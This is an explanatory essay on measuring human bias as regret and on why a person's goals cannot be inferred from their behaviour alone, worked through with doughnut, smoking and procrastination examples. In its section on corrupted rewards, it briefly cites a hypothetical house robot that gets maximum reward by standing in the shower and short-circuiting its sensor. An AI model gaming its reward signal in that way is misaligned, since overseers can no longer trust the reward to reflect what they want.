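# Regret as a measure of human bias, and the problem of inferring what biased people want

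## Goals, behaviour and the process that connects them

In decision theory and machine learning, a person's regret is the value they lose by not making the best choices for their own goals. It need not match the emotion of the same name, since people can lose a great deal by their choices and feel content, or feel bitter about the best choice open to them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proposed using regret to measure human biases, though the paper is mainly about whether anyone can work out what people want by watching what they do. Measuring biases and inferring goals are hard to separate because people often act against their own goals, and an observer who does not know how they go wrong cannot infer their goals from their actions.

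### A bias or a preference?

A person can smoke every day while wishing to quit and regarding the smoking as regrettable. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses this case to show how an observer can predict someone well and still misjudge what they value. Many smokers are in this position. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues) reports that 28.8 million American adults smoked cigarettes in 2022. While 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, only 8.8% had recently succeeded.

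Perhaps these smokers want cigarettes more than they want to quit, in which case their smoking shows a preference. Or perhaps they do want to quit, but something keeps going wrong between wanting and doing, in which case it shows a bias. Asking them doesn't settle the question, because answering a survey is also behaviour, and people say they want to quit for many reasons, including that a doctor is listening. Their answers are evidence, but they need interpreting just as the smoking does.

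Anyone who acts on a wrong interpretation of someone's behaviour can do harm. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host should refill the bowl if the guest loved the chips, but a refill makes things worse if the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Online platforms risk the same mistake when they treat clicks and viewing time as a record of what users want. Economists call the assumption that people choose what they prefer revealed preference.

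Kleinberg and colleagues split the guest into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one, and treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the real ones. Most readers will probably agree with them about chips. But they adopt this perspective before the analysis, and no amount of data on chip consumption would have established it.

### States, rewards, policies and values

A *state* is the situation a person is in, and an *action* is something they can do in that state. Actions change the state, and chance sometimes affects the result. For example, smoking a cigarette ends this morning's craving and makes a craving tomorrow more likely.

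A *reward function*, R, represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The reward can reflect anything the person cares about, including pleasure, money or health. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the person does in every situation, including those they never meet, so it contains more than any record of past behaviour could.

*Value* is the total reward that a policy is expected to bring from a given situation onward. In the usual formulation, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also adopt, later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them at each step, so that

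value = expected total of (reward now) + γ × (reward one step later) + γ² × (reward two steps later) + …

Suppose a cigarette brings an immediate reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.2 on each of the next ten days. Without discounting, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, so smoking it is a mistake. With a daily discount factor γ of 0.9, the total is about −0.17, and smoking is still a mistake. With γ at 0.8, the total is about 0.29, and smoking becomes the right choice. A change in patience can therefore make the same decision right or wrong even when the rewards and penalties stay fixed, so somebody has to decide whether impatience is part of what the smoker wants or part of the smoker's error.

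An *optimal policy* takes only actions that lead to the highest attainable value. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy, and may have several. Optimality is relative to a reward function, so smoking every day is optimal for someone whose reward function makes its benefits outweigh its harms.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Economists had been doing something very similar since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

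The method can work at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application is one that used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route recommendations based on the result improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24%. However, choosing a route is a favourable case, because few people regularly take a road they wish they didn't take.

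To get from behaviour to reward, the observer needs an assumption about how the one arises from the other. The simplest is that people choose optimally. Since people plainly make mistakes, many researchers assume instead that they are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose better actions more often, without always choosing the best. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on, then

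probability of a in s = exp(β Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β Q(s, a′)) over all available actions a′.

The parameter β sets how strongly the person favours actions with higher value. When β is near zero, they choose almost at random, and as it grows, they get closer to always choosing the best action. When β is 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and an action worth three units more is about 20 times as likely. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have often treated this randomness as error, whereas economists usually assume that the person has reasons the observer cannot see.

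The formula can give the wrong answer about what the smoker wants. With only two actions, it assigns the better one a probability of at least one half, whatever β is. Suppose the smoker chooses afresh each day between smoking and abstaining, and abstaining is better by the smoker's own standards. The chance of thirty smoking days in a row is then at most one in 2³⁰, roughly one in a billion. Anyone who fits this model to a month of steady smoking will conclude, with great confidence, that the smoker prefers to smoke, and more such data will only strengthen that conclusion.

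Evans and colleagues constructed a small example in which the inferred preference depends on whether the model allows for temptation. A simulated diner gets doughnuts on two occasions out of three and on the other takes a long detour to a vegetarian café, avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route. Allowing for the possibility that the diner gives in to nearby temptations, they computed a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. Without that possibility, the same choices point to a preference for doughnuts, and the detour has to be treated as random error. Fifty people judged the same three episodes, and 54% of them, plus or minus 7 points, favoured the café. This is too close to an even split to show that people generally infer a preference for the café, but it shows that many of them do not simply count choices.

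How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward function is for. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function that misstates a skilled performer's aims is acceptable to someone who only wants to imitate the performer, so long as it improves the imitation, but not to someone who wants to know what the performer wants. Research on inferring what people want has not got very far in dealing with human error. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason within limits, even though humans are evidently not perfect optimisers, since programs now beat all of them at chess.

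### The planner

Armstrong and Mindermann give a name to whatever connects a person's goals to their behaviour. They call it the *planner*. It is a function p that takes in a reward function and returns a policy:

p(R) = policy.

The reward function R represents only what the person wants. The planner p represents how they act on it, including all their good sense, biases and limitations. If a planner and a reward function together produce the observed policy, they form a *planner-reward pair*, or a decomposition of that policy.

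The disagreement about the smoker is between two pairs of planner and reward function. In one, the planner is flawless and cigarettes are worth smoking under the reward function. In the other, they are not worth smoking, but the planner gives too much weight to the next five minutes. Both pairs produce the policy of smoking every day, so an observer cannot tell from the policy alone which pair is correct.

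The planner is hard to observe because it covers every possible reward function. A full description of the smoker's planner would include what the smoker would do if they wanted something else entirely, but at any given moment we can only see them act on their current wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine the planner and the reward function.

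### Bias, noise and limited capacity

A planner's errors can be *bias*, which recurs in the same direction, or *noise*, which varies unpredictably. For example, two colleagues might both misjudge how long it takes to get to work. Anna arrives about fifteen minutes late every day, while Ben is early on some days and late on others, with no pattern. Averaged over a year, Ben's noise mostly cancels out, but Anna's bias still makes her about fifteen minutes late. A Boltzmann-rational model treats errors as noise, so it suits Ben quite well, but an observer who uses it on Anna will conclude that she likes being late.

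Armstrong and Mindermann also list limited cognitive capacity, which leads people to forget things, plan only a short way ahead and hold false beliefs. It deserves separate treatment because it can look like either of the others. A chess player who never sees more than three moves ahead makes errors that follow a pattern, while one who occasionally loses track of a bishop makes irregular errors. Both kinds of error depend on how hard the problem is and would vanish in noughts and crosses, so we can't infer from a lost game of chess that the player wanted to lose.

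Limited capacity also makes it harder to tell a mistake from a sensible precaution. Skalse and Abate imagine a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works out. A perfect planner might choose the faster route, but a traveller who knows they sometimes miss connections may do better on the direct train. It would be odd to call that choice a bias just because a more capable traveller would choose differently.

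### The proposal to measure bias by regret

Section 6.1 of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper connects regret with bias. It starts from the common feeling that one knows irrationality when one sees it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that recognising a bias is a long way from specifying it. Their example is anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later judgement. In the experiment they cite, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A proper account of those people's planners would have to give the size of the effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also ask whether people can judge who is more or less susceptible to the bias, and whether one can quantify it for a single person rather than over a sample.

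The paper then gives regret as an example of a number that can express the form and extent of a bias. For a given planner-reward pair, the regret in any state is the value of the best policy minus the value of the actual policy, both under the same reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not answer the two questions, and their argument does not require measuring a real person's regret. They are trying to show that any believable planner-reward pair is complicated. A pair with enough information to give a figure for regret in every state contains a great deal of information, so a search for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour is unlikely to find it. The proposal is precise as a definition, but they never try it out as a measurement. Using it requires already knowing the person's reward function, which is what the observer set out to find.

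Three questions remain. What does regret measure, and does it match what people ordinarily mean by a bias? Can anyone measure it for one person, who makes only so many choices and may never face the same one twice? And how much could we learn from the result about what that person wants, when calculating it already requires an assumption about their wants?

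## Regret defined and worked through

In symbols, Armstrong and Mindermann's regret for a planner-reward pair (p, R) in a situation s is

Reg(p, R)(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s), where π = p(R).

Here V^π(s) is the value of following the person's policy π from s onward, and V*(s) is the value of following the best policy. No policy can beat the best one, so regret is never negative, and it is zero only when the person's policy does as well as the best one.

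The formula gives a person a separate regret for each situation. The planner affects these regrets only through the policy, so two people who want the same things and do the same things have the same regrets, even if one reasons carefully and the other is lucky.

### The doughnut example

Here is the calculation for a small invented problem, a simplified version of the walks to the café that Evans and colleagues simulated.

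Someone at home wants lunch. The short street to the café costs 1 unit of effort and passes a doughnut shop. The long street costs 2 and passes no shop. Lunch at the café is worth 10. A doughnut brings 8 at once and −4 later in the afternoon, so it is worth 4 in total, and anyone who eats one skips the café. There is no discounting. That leaves three plans:

- short street, then café: −1 + 10 = 9
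- long street, then café: −2 + 10 = 8
- short street, then doughnut: −1 + 8 − 4 = 3

The best plan yields 9, so V*(home) = 9.

Nina, Sofia and Robin all have this reward function but different planners. Nina halves every reward that is not immediate, and she does not foresee that she will do the same later. From home, the short street followed by the café looks worth −1 + 5 = 4, and the long street looks worth −2 + 5 = 3. A doughnut looks worth only 2, so she takes the short street intending to walk past the shop. In front of the shop, however, the 8 is immediate and only the −4 is halved, so the doughnut looks worth 8 − 2 = 6. The café is still a walk away and looks worth 5, so she eats the doughnut. Her policy is worth 3, and her regret at home is 9 − 3 = 6.

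Sofia halves future rewards just as Nina does, but she knows that she does. She can tell that she would end up with a doughnut if she took the short street, so from home she values that street at −1 + 2 = 1. She values the long street at 3, so she takes it. Her policy is worth 8, and her regret is 1.

Robin, who doesn't halve anything, takes the short street and usually walks on to the café, but one time in six he eats a doughnut for no particular reason. On average he gets −1 + (5/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 4) = 8, so his regret is also 1.

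Economists call Nina's and Sofia's habit *present bias*. They describe people like Nina, who do not expect to be biased later, as naive, and people like Sofia as sophisticated.

### Regret for a single choice

Nina loses 6 somewhere between home and lunch, but the figure does not show where. *Step regret* is what one action loses against the best action, assuming optimal choices afterwards:

step regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

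where Q*(s, a) is the same quantity as Q(s, a) in the Boltzmann-rational formula. At home, the short street is the best possible start, so Nina's step regret there is 9 − 9 = 0. At the shop, the best she can still get is 10 and the doughnut is worth 4, so her step regret is 6. Sofia's step regret at home is 9 − 8 = 1.

Without discounting, the step regrets along a person's path add up to the regret of the whole path. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) uses this sum to model how people compare two stretches of behaviour, and shows why the addition works. When an action's result is certain, its step regret equals the best value available before it, minus the reward it brings, minus the best value available after it. Over several steps, the best value at each intermediate point is subtracted once and added once,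 so it cancels. For Nina, the sum is (9 + 1 − 10) + (10 − 4) = 6. Robin loses nothing at home and loses 6 at the shop one time in six, which averages 1. If chance affects what happens after an action, Q* averages over the possible results, so bad luck does not count as a mistake.

Knox and colleagues also give an example of two paths with the same total reward but different regret. Each path has two steps, and every step has a reward of −1, so both total −2. One path is optimal and has regret 0, while the other has regret 4. Two steps directly away from a destination would produce a regret of 4, since each step has a reward of −1 and also makes the remaining journey one step longer.

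Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a different comparison in a footnote on anchoring. To isolate that bias, they propose contrasting a person's policy with the same policy made optimal for one turn only. This is *one-turn regret*, and it can be written as

one-turn regret = max over a of Q^π(s, a) − Q^π(s, π(s)),

where Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and then carrying on as usual. If Nina took the long street just once, she would reach the café and get 8 instead of her usual 3, so her one-turn regret at home is 5. Sofia's is 0. Since she would eat the doughnut if she passed it, the long street is the best start she can make.

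| | Regret at home | Step regret at home | One-turn regret at home | Regret at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina (biased, does not foresee it) | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Sofia (biased, foresees it) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Robin (noisy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Step regret and one-turn regret lead to opposite judgments of the two women's choices at home. Taking the short street is faultless for someone who will walk past the shop, but a serious mistake for someone who won't. A friend who could give Nina only one piece of advice, before she left the house, should use one-turn regret and tell her to take the long street. Step regret is better for finding where the error happens, which in Nina's case is at the shop, but it also assigns Sofia a regret of 1 for a precaution that saves her 5.

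Unlike step regrets, one-turn regrets do not add up to the total loss. Nina's are 5 at home and 6 at the shop, a sum of 11, but her whole walk loses only 6. Correcting either choice would get her to the café, so the sum counts the benefit of having lunch there twice.

The footnote's wording also allows another reading, in which the person makes the choice a perfect planner would make and then makes later decisions as usual. Sofia would then take the short street, eat the doughnut and get 3 instead of 8, so her measured regret would be −5. A negative regret is hard to interpret here, so the formula with the maximum is the better choice. The two readings will rarely differ for anchoring, because buying a box of chocolates seldom changes how someone makes later decisions.

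### How large a bias is and how much it costs

Regret measures how much a person loses because of a bias, which can be very different from how large the bias is. Suppose a box of chocolates is worth $10 to a shopper, and an irrelevant high number raises the most she will pay to $15. If the box costs $8, she buys it with or without this anchor. If it costs $20, she doesn't buy it either way. The anchor changes her decision only at prices between $10 and $15. At $12, for example, she pays $2 more than the box is worth to her, so her one-turn regret is $2. The anchor raises the most she will pay by $5 in all three cases, but she has regret only when the box costs $12.

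A present bias can also be harmless. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) gives the example of someone who has to write a report that becomes more costly with each day's delay. Say it costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and the writer feels immediate costs at double their true size.

A naive writer compares 2 for doing the report on Thursday with 1.5 for doing it on Friday, and waits. On Friday the comparison is 3 against 2.25, so the writer waits again, does it on Saturday, when the figure is 2.25, and has a regret of 1.25. A sophisticated writer sees on Thursday that waiting will mean doing the report on Saturday. Since 2 is less than 2.25, this writer does it on Thursday and has no regret, despite having the same bias.

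If the report is due on Friday instead, both writers compare 2 with 1.5 on Thursday, both wait, and both have a regret of 0.5. The sophisticated writer does worse with the tighter deadline, because only the prospect of an unpleasant Saturday had made Thursday look attractive. So we can't infer a person's bias from their regret without knowing their deadlines.

Kleinberg and his co-authors also worked out the worst cases over all tasks of this kind. When people are only trying to keep costs down, a sophisticated person's total cost is never more than b times the lowest possible, where b is the factor by which they inflate immediate costs. A naive person's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When people are collecting rewards, the naive person always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, while the sophisticated person can get an exponentially small share of it. These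 results don't describe average outcomes, but they rule out any general claim that foresight reduces regret.

In *Present-Biased Optimization*, Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2020) extended this work to other kinds of task. They found that the ratio of a present-biased person's cost to the lowest possible cost may vary significantly with the problem's constraints.

### Equal regret from different causes

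Sofia and Robin both have a regret of 1 at home, but for different reasons. Sofia regularly gives up a little to avoid a temptation, whereas Robin loses nothing on most days and 6 on a few. If the council closed the long street, Sofia would have to pass the shop, and her regret would jump to 6. Robin never uses the long street, so his regret would stay at 1. Nobody could predict this difference from knowing only that both had a regret of 1.

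Even a person's actual path can leave the cause of their behavior unclear. For a walk like Nina's, the model Evans and colleagues built to infer preferences produced two possible explanations, either that the walker was naive about a present bias or that the walker's choices were very noisy.

Sofia's regret also depends heavily on the situation. It is 1 at home and 6 at the shop, because she would eat the doughnut if it were in front of her. In ordinary life she never goes near the shop, so her regret is 1 per lunch. A psychologist who offered her doughnuts in a laboratory would see only the 6, and might conclude that she is as badly off as Nina. Averaging the two situations with equal weights gives 3.5 for Sofia, 6 for Nina and 1 for Robin, but the choice of equal weights needs to be justified. Weighting each situation by how often a person meets it seems natural, although people then get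 credit for avoiding their weak spots, and whether they deserve it depends on what the measurement is for.

### Other meanings of regret

Several fields use the word for different quantities, and it is easy to take a result about one for a result about another.

In *online learning*, a part of machine learning that studies decisions made in rounds, regret usually compares a learner's total result with that of the best single choice in hindsight. Suppose a train takes 30 minutes every day, while a bus takes 20 minutes in dry weather and 50 in rain. Over five dry days and five wet ones, always taking the train takes 300 minutes and always taking the bus takes 350. A commuter who takes the train every day has zero hindsight regret, because no fixed choice would have been better. But she could have looked out of the window each morning and taken the bus on dry days, for a total of 250 minutes.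 If all she wants is to save time, her regret in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense is 50 minutes. A commuter who does look out of the window has a regret of 0 in that sense and a hindsight regret of −50.

In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) considers a person who must act without knowing which of several possible facts is true. He defines the person's *loss* as the difference between what they could have got if they had known the truth and what they get. His *minimax rule*, which others call minimax regret, recommends the act whose greatest possible loss is smallest.

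One of his examples concerns a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1. Using it brings 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Using a defective ladder therefore carries a loss of 9, the difference between −1 and −10, while throwing away a sound one carries a loss of 2. If the owner has good reason to think one ladder in ten is defective, using it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, which is better than −1. The owner therefore uses the ladder, but it turns out to be defective and the owner falls. The loss in Savage's sense is 9, but the regret is 0, because using the ladder was the best policy for someone who could not see the defect. A measure of bias needs this distinction to avoid counting people as irrational when they were only unlucky.

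Savage noticed that some people called his quantity regret, but he avoided the word because he thought it was charged with emotion and might suggest that people always find out what they have lost. Both worries apply to the regret of a planner-reward pair, since Nina may never suspect that she is losing 6.

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a theory of felt regret, and so did David Bell. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, considers someone who makes a risky decision and then learns that another option would have turned out better. This knowledge can bring a sense of loss, which people may give up money to avoid. He argues that such people will show some of the behaviour that looks paradoxical if one assumes they care only about money.

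Suppose a woman can have $40 for certain or toss a fair coin for $100 or nothing. The toss is worth $50 on average, so if she wants only money, taking the $40 has a regret of $10. But suppose that losing the toss would also make her feel regret, and that this would be as bad for her as losing $30. The toss is then worth (100 − 30) ÷ 2 = $35, so she is right to take the $40, and taking it has a regret of zero. This calculation includes felt regret in the reward function because it is something she wants to avoid. Someone who considers the feeling irrational could leave it out and describe her caution as a bias that costs $10. Bell leans towards including it, suggesting that a theory with felt regret may be a more convincing guide to good decisions as well as a better description of actual ones. Felt regret may also be evidence about what people want.

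### Comparing one person's regret with another's

The numbers in a reward function have no natural zero and no natural unit. The missing zero doesn't affect regret. In another of Savage's examples, a person pays a tax of 10 or receives a bonus of 20, depending on a coin toss, and separately pays 8 for a wrong guess. The tax and the bonus don't affect the loss, because no decision could change them. Similarly, if Nina, Sofia and Robin each found 5 units on the doorstep every morning, all their plans would be worth 5 more and their regrets would still be 6, 1 and 1.

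This holds for a constant added to the whole walk. A constant added to every step is harmless only if all plans have the same number of steps or the steps go on forever. Otherwise, a bonus for each step favours longer plans and can change which plan is best.

Regret also has no unit, which causes more trouble. If we multiply every reward by 10, Nina and Sofia make the same choices, but their regrets become 60 and 10. We could compare them only because the example gave them the same reward function. To say that one real person's regret of 60 is worse than another's regret of 10, we would first have to put their rewards on a common scale. Armstrong and Mindermann confine all rewards to the range from −1 to 1, but this does not solve the problem, because someone could divide every reward by 10 and stay within the range.

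One remedy is to divide regret by the gap between the best and the worst available values:

normalised regret = regret ÷ (best value − worst value).

In the doughnut example, the best plan is worth 9 and the worst is worth 3, so the gap is 6. Nina's normalised regret is 6/6 = 1, and Sofia's and Robin's are each 1/6. Adding the same constant to every plan's total reward, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, does not change these figures.

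But dividing by the gap assumes that the gap matters equally to everyone. Suppose one person hardly cares where they eat, and another has not eaten since yesterday. If both follow their worst plan, both score 1. That may be acceptable to a researcher measuring how well people pursue their goals, but it would mislead anyone deciding whom to help first.

The result also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose there is a third street with a broken bridge, and walking down it is worth −51. None of the three would take that street, but adding it to the list increases the gap from 6 to 60. Nina's score falls from 1 to 0.1, so she appears much more rational because of an option she would never choose.

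For tasks that involve only costs, researchers often divide the person's cost by the lowest possible cost. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, call this ratio a "price of irrationality". They found that it can become very large only in tasks that contain, roughly speaking, a long version of a procrastination problem described by the economist George Akerlof. For the naive report writer, the ratio is 2.25 ÷ 1 = 2.25. The units cancel, and adding a disastrous option that nobody takes doesn't change the ratio.

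However, the ratio is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. If formatting the report adds 1 to both totals, whichever day the writer does it, the ratio drops to 3.25 ÷ 2, or about 1.6, while the regret stays at 1.25. None of these versions is right for every purpose, and a figure for someone's regret means little without the scale and the list of options used to calculate it.

### The same walks with a different goal

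So far we have assumed that the doughnut is worth 4. Suppose instead that it is worth 15 and that all three people behave as before. The best plan is now to take the short street and eat the doughnut, which yields 14. Nina does that, so her regret falls from 6 to 0. Sofia still walks the long way to the café and gets 8, so her regret rises from 1 to 6. Robin gets about 9.8 on average, so his regret rises from 1 to about 4.2.

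| Value of the doughnut | Nina's regret | Sofia's regret | Robin's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | about 0.2 |
| 15 | 0 | 6 | about 4.2 |

The ranking of Nina and Sofia reverses when the doughnut is worth 9, which is still less than lunch at the café. Nina then loses 1 by giving in to the doughnut, and Sofia loses an extra 1 in walking to avoid it. A modest error about how much someone likes doughnuts can therefore change who is judged more biased.

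Changing the goal also changes what we have to believe about the planners. If the doughnut is worth 15, Nina could be a perfect planner, but she could equally be halving future rewards, which would now lead her to the same doughnut. If Sofia wanted the doughnut that much, and knew that she halved future rewards, she would take the short street. Her detour would therefore need another cause, such as a false belief that roadworks had closed the short street. An observer who has seen only the walks could accept either account of Sofia, and would put her regret at 1 or 6 depending on which they chose.

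## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a person's regret

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that no amount of watching Sofia is enough by itself to settle whether her regret is 1 or 6. They first circulated their paper under a blunter title, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*.

A short proof, which is hard to dispute, shows that a person's behaviour puts no limit on what the person might want. There is also an argument that preferring simple explanations does not help, but it depends on a claim given without proof.

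To rule out missing data as the problem, they let the observer know the person's whole policy, so nothing the person does could come as a surprise. They also assume, mainly to keep the mathematics simple, that the person always does the same thing in the same situation. This is true of Nina and Sofia, but not of Robin.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Theorem 1 is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy, which proves the theorem.

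Suppose someone claims that Nina most wants to lie face down on the pavement. She never does this, but they can reply that her planner turns every wish into a walk to the doughnut shop. Nothing Nina does contradicts this absurd story. We reject it because we already believe that people's actions have something to do with their wants, and we did not learn that from her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the theorem with David Hume's point that facts about what is never establish, on their own, what ought to be.

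Behaviour rules out some combinations of planner and reward function. If Nina plans perfectly, a doughnut must be worth at least 10 to her, or she would have gone to the café. If she halves future rewards, a doughnut worth 4 is enough to explain her choice. This is how Evans and colleagues could learn something about their simulated diners. Their model contained only six planners, and none of them worked against its own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann are not surprised that the inference went well with so few planners.

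Since the reward function could be anything, the regret could be anywhere from zero to the largest loss the situation allows. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the doughnut example, the three plans are worth −9, −8 and −3, and the best is the short street followed by a doughnut.

| | Regret with the original rewards | Regret with the rewards reversed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 6 | 0 | 6 |
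| Sofia | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Robin | 1 | 5 | 6 |

All three people behave as before, but Nina, who was the most biased of them, is now the only one with no regret. The sum is the same in each row because it equals the gap between the best plan and the worst. A plan that falls short of the best one by some amount beats it by the same amount in the reversed problem, where the best plan has become the worst.

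### Choosing for someone whose goal is unknown

Suppose an assistant has to choose Nina's lunch without knowing whether her rewards are the original ones or the reversed ones. If its plan is worth v under the original rewards, its regret is 9 − v if those are her rewards and v − 3 if the reversed ones are. These add up to 6, so whatever plan it chooses, at least one of them must be 3 or more. The best it can do is keep both at 3, for example by tossing a coin between the best plan and the worst.

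Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. To prove this, they take the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies and pair it with its negative. Watching the person cannot rule out either one because, by Theorem 1, both are compatible with whatever the person does.

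The bound applies to the worst-case reward function, so it does not show that assistants will usually do badly. If the assistant had good reason to put the chance of reversed rewards at one in a million, it could send Nina to the café and expect almost no regret. But it could not have inferred that probability from her behaviour.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already proved a bound of the same form in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, for machines that learn from a reward signal that may be faulty. In one of their examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot cannot tell whether this reward is false, or whether the shower is good and the reward for baking cakes is false. For every world with some true rewards and some fault, there is another in which the true rewards are reversed and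 the fault cancels the reversal, so the robot observes the same things in both.

One of the conference reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper noticed that a planner turns a goal into behaviour much as a fault turns the true reward into the signal. The reviewer thought that adapting the theorem had therefore not taken much work. That seems fair, and the reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution anyway.

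The bound depends on how many goals remain possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, where the goal is to be in one or the other. An agent that doesn't know which can do no better than alternate between them, and it then loses half of the attainable value under either goal. The paper's general theorem requires the set of possible reward functions to be rich enough.

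The difficulty can disappear when the set of possible rewards is smaller. If the assistant knew that a doughnut was worth between 4 and 9 to Nina, and knew the other rewards, it could take her to the café by the short street and have no regret. But Everitt and colleagues found that, even under strong simplifying assumptions, some learners still had nearly the maximum regret when they tried to allow for the faults.

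### Observing the person in more situations

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguish two sources of this ambiguity for people who choose optimally. *Representational* ambiguity arises because different numbers can describe the same wants, as when we multiply every reward by 10. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when the observer has seen the person in too few environments. Amin and Singh prove that an observer can eliminate experimental ambiguity by choosing the right environments, such as several terrains for a driver to cross or several mazes for a mouse.

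Suppose we vary the quality of lunch at the café and find that someone at the shop door eats the doughnut when lunch is worth less than 12 and walks on when it is worth more. If they choose optimally, the doughnut is worth 12 to them.

Nina, who halves future rewards, behaves in this way. In front of the shop, the doughnut looks worth 6 to her and lunch looks worth half its true value, so she too switches when lunch is worth 12. At home, she takes the short street whatever lunch is worth, as the optimal chooser would. Offering her a hundred different lunches could establish the figure of 12 precisely, but it would not show whether she is an optimal chooser for whom a doughnut is worth 12 or a present-biased one for whom it is worth 4. When lunch is worth 10, as in the original example, her regret is 0 if she is the optimal chooser and 6 if she is present-biased.

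A different experiment would be harder to explain if Nina is an optimal chooser. If she had to order her food a day ahead, both meals would be in the future and she would choose the café, which an optimal chooser with a taste for doughnuts would not do. Someone who believed she was an optimal chooser could reply that she likes a doughnut bought on impulse but not one ordered in advance. This starts to look like an excuse, but it is possible because a reward function can assign different values to the same food in different situations. Each new experiment may force a change to some explanation, but by Theorem 1, every reward function can still be paired with some planner that accounts for her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat unknown irrationality as a separate source of ambiguity, which observing the person in many tasks need not remove.

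Asking Nina would not help either, since her answer, like the smokers' answers, is more behaviour to interpret. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, extends the point to psychology papers, fiction and everything else people write. An observer can treat all of it as behaviour to predict, just as we might predict a dishonest politician's speech without believing it. Armstrong accepts that people can judge fairly well what others want, but they do so using assumptions about how to read one another. An observer needs a similar *normative assumption*, about what counts as rational or as wanted, before this writing can reveal what people want.

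### Explanations that fit perfectly and say nothing sensible

The planner in the proof of Theorem 1 looks like a trick. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not rule it out, because tricks of this sort are among the simplest explanations. They describe three *degenerate pairs*, which reproduce the policy exactly but give no sensible account of what the person wants. All three are easy to build for Nina, who takes the short street from home and eats the doughnut at the shop.

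The *indifferent pair* consists of a reward function that is zero everywhere and a planner that returns Nina's policy whatever reward function it is given. Under this pair, Nina wants nothing but still walks to the doughnut shop. Every plan is worth 0, so her regret is 0.

In the *greedy pair*, the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for doing what Nina does in each situation and 0 for anything else. She gets 1 for taking the short street and 1 for eating the doughnut. No plan can earn more than this total of 2, so her regret is again 0. On this account she has no biases, because all she wants is to do what she does.

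The *reversed greedy pair* changes the sign of both parts. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what Nina does and 0 for anything else. The two reversals cancel, so the pair produces the same policy. But Nina now always does the one thing she doesn't want to do, and loses 1 at every step. She gets −2 in total, while taking the long street would have brought her 0, so her regret is 2 at home and 1 at the shop.

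| Explanation of Nina's policy | What she wants | Regret at home | Regret at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| She halves future rewards | lunch at the café | 6 | 6 |
| Indifferent pair | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy pair | to do what she does | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed greedy pair | to do anything else | 2 | 1 |

A footnote in the published paper gives the regret of the reversed greedy pair as −1 per step, but regret cannot be negative under the paper's definition. The minus sign is probably left over from the first version, which measured irrationality as the actual reward minus the best one, rather than the reverse.

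### Simplicity and the length of programs

Preferring simple hypotheses usually works well. If ten points lie on a line, many curves pass through them, but we choose the straight line, which usually predicts the eleventh point better than an elaborate curve does. Theorems like the ones above show that nothing can be learned if anything is possible, but they often matter little in practice once we prefer simple hypotheses.

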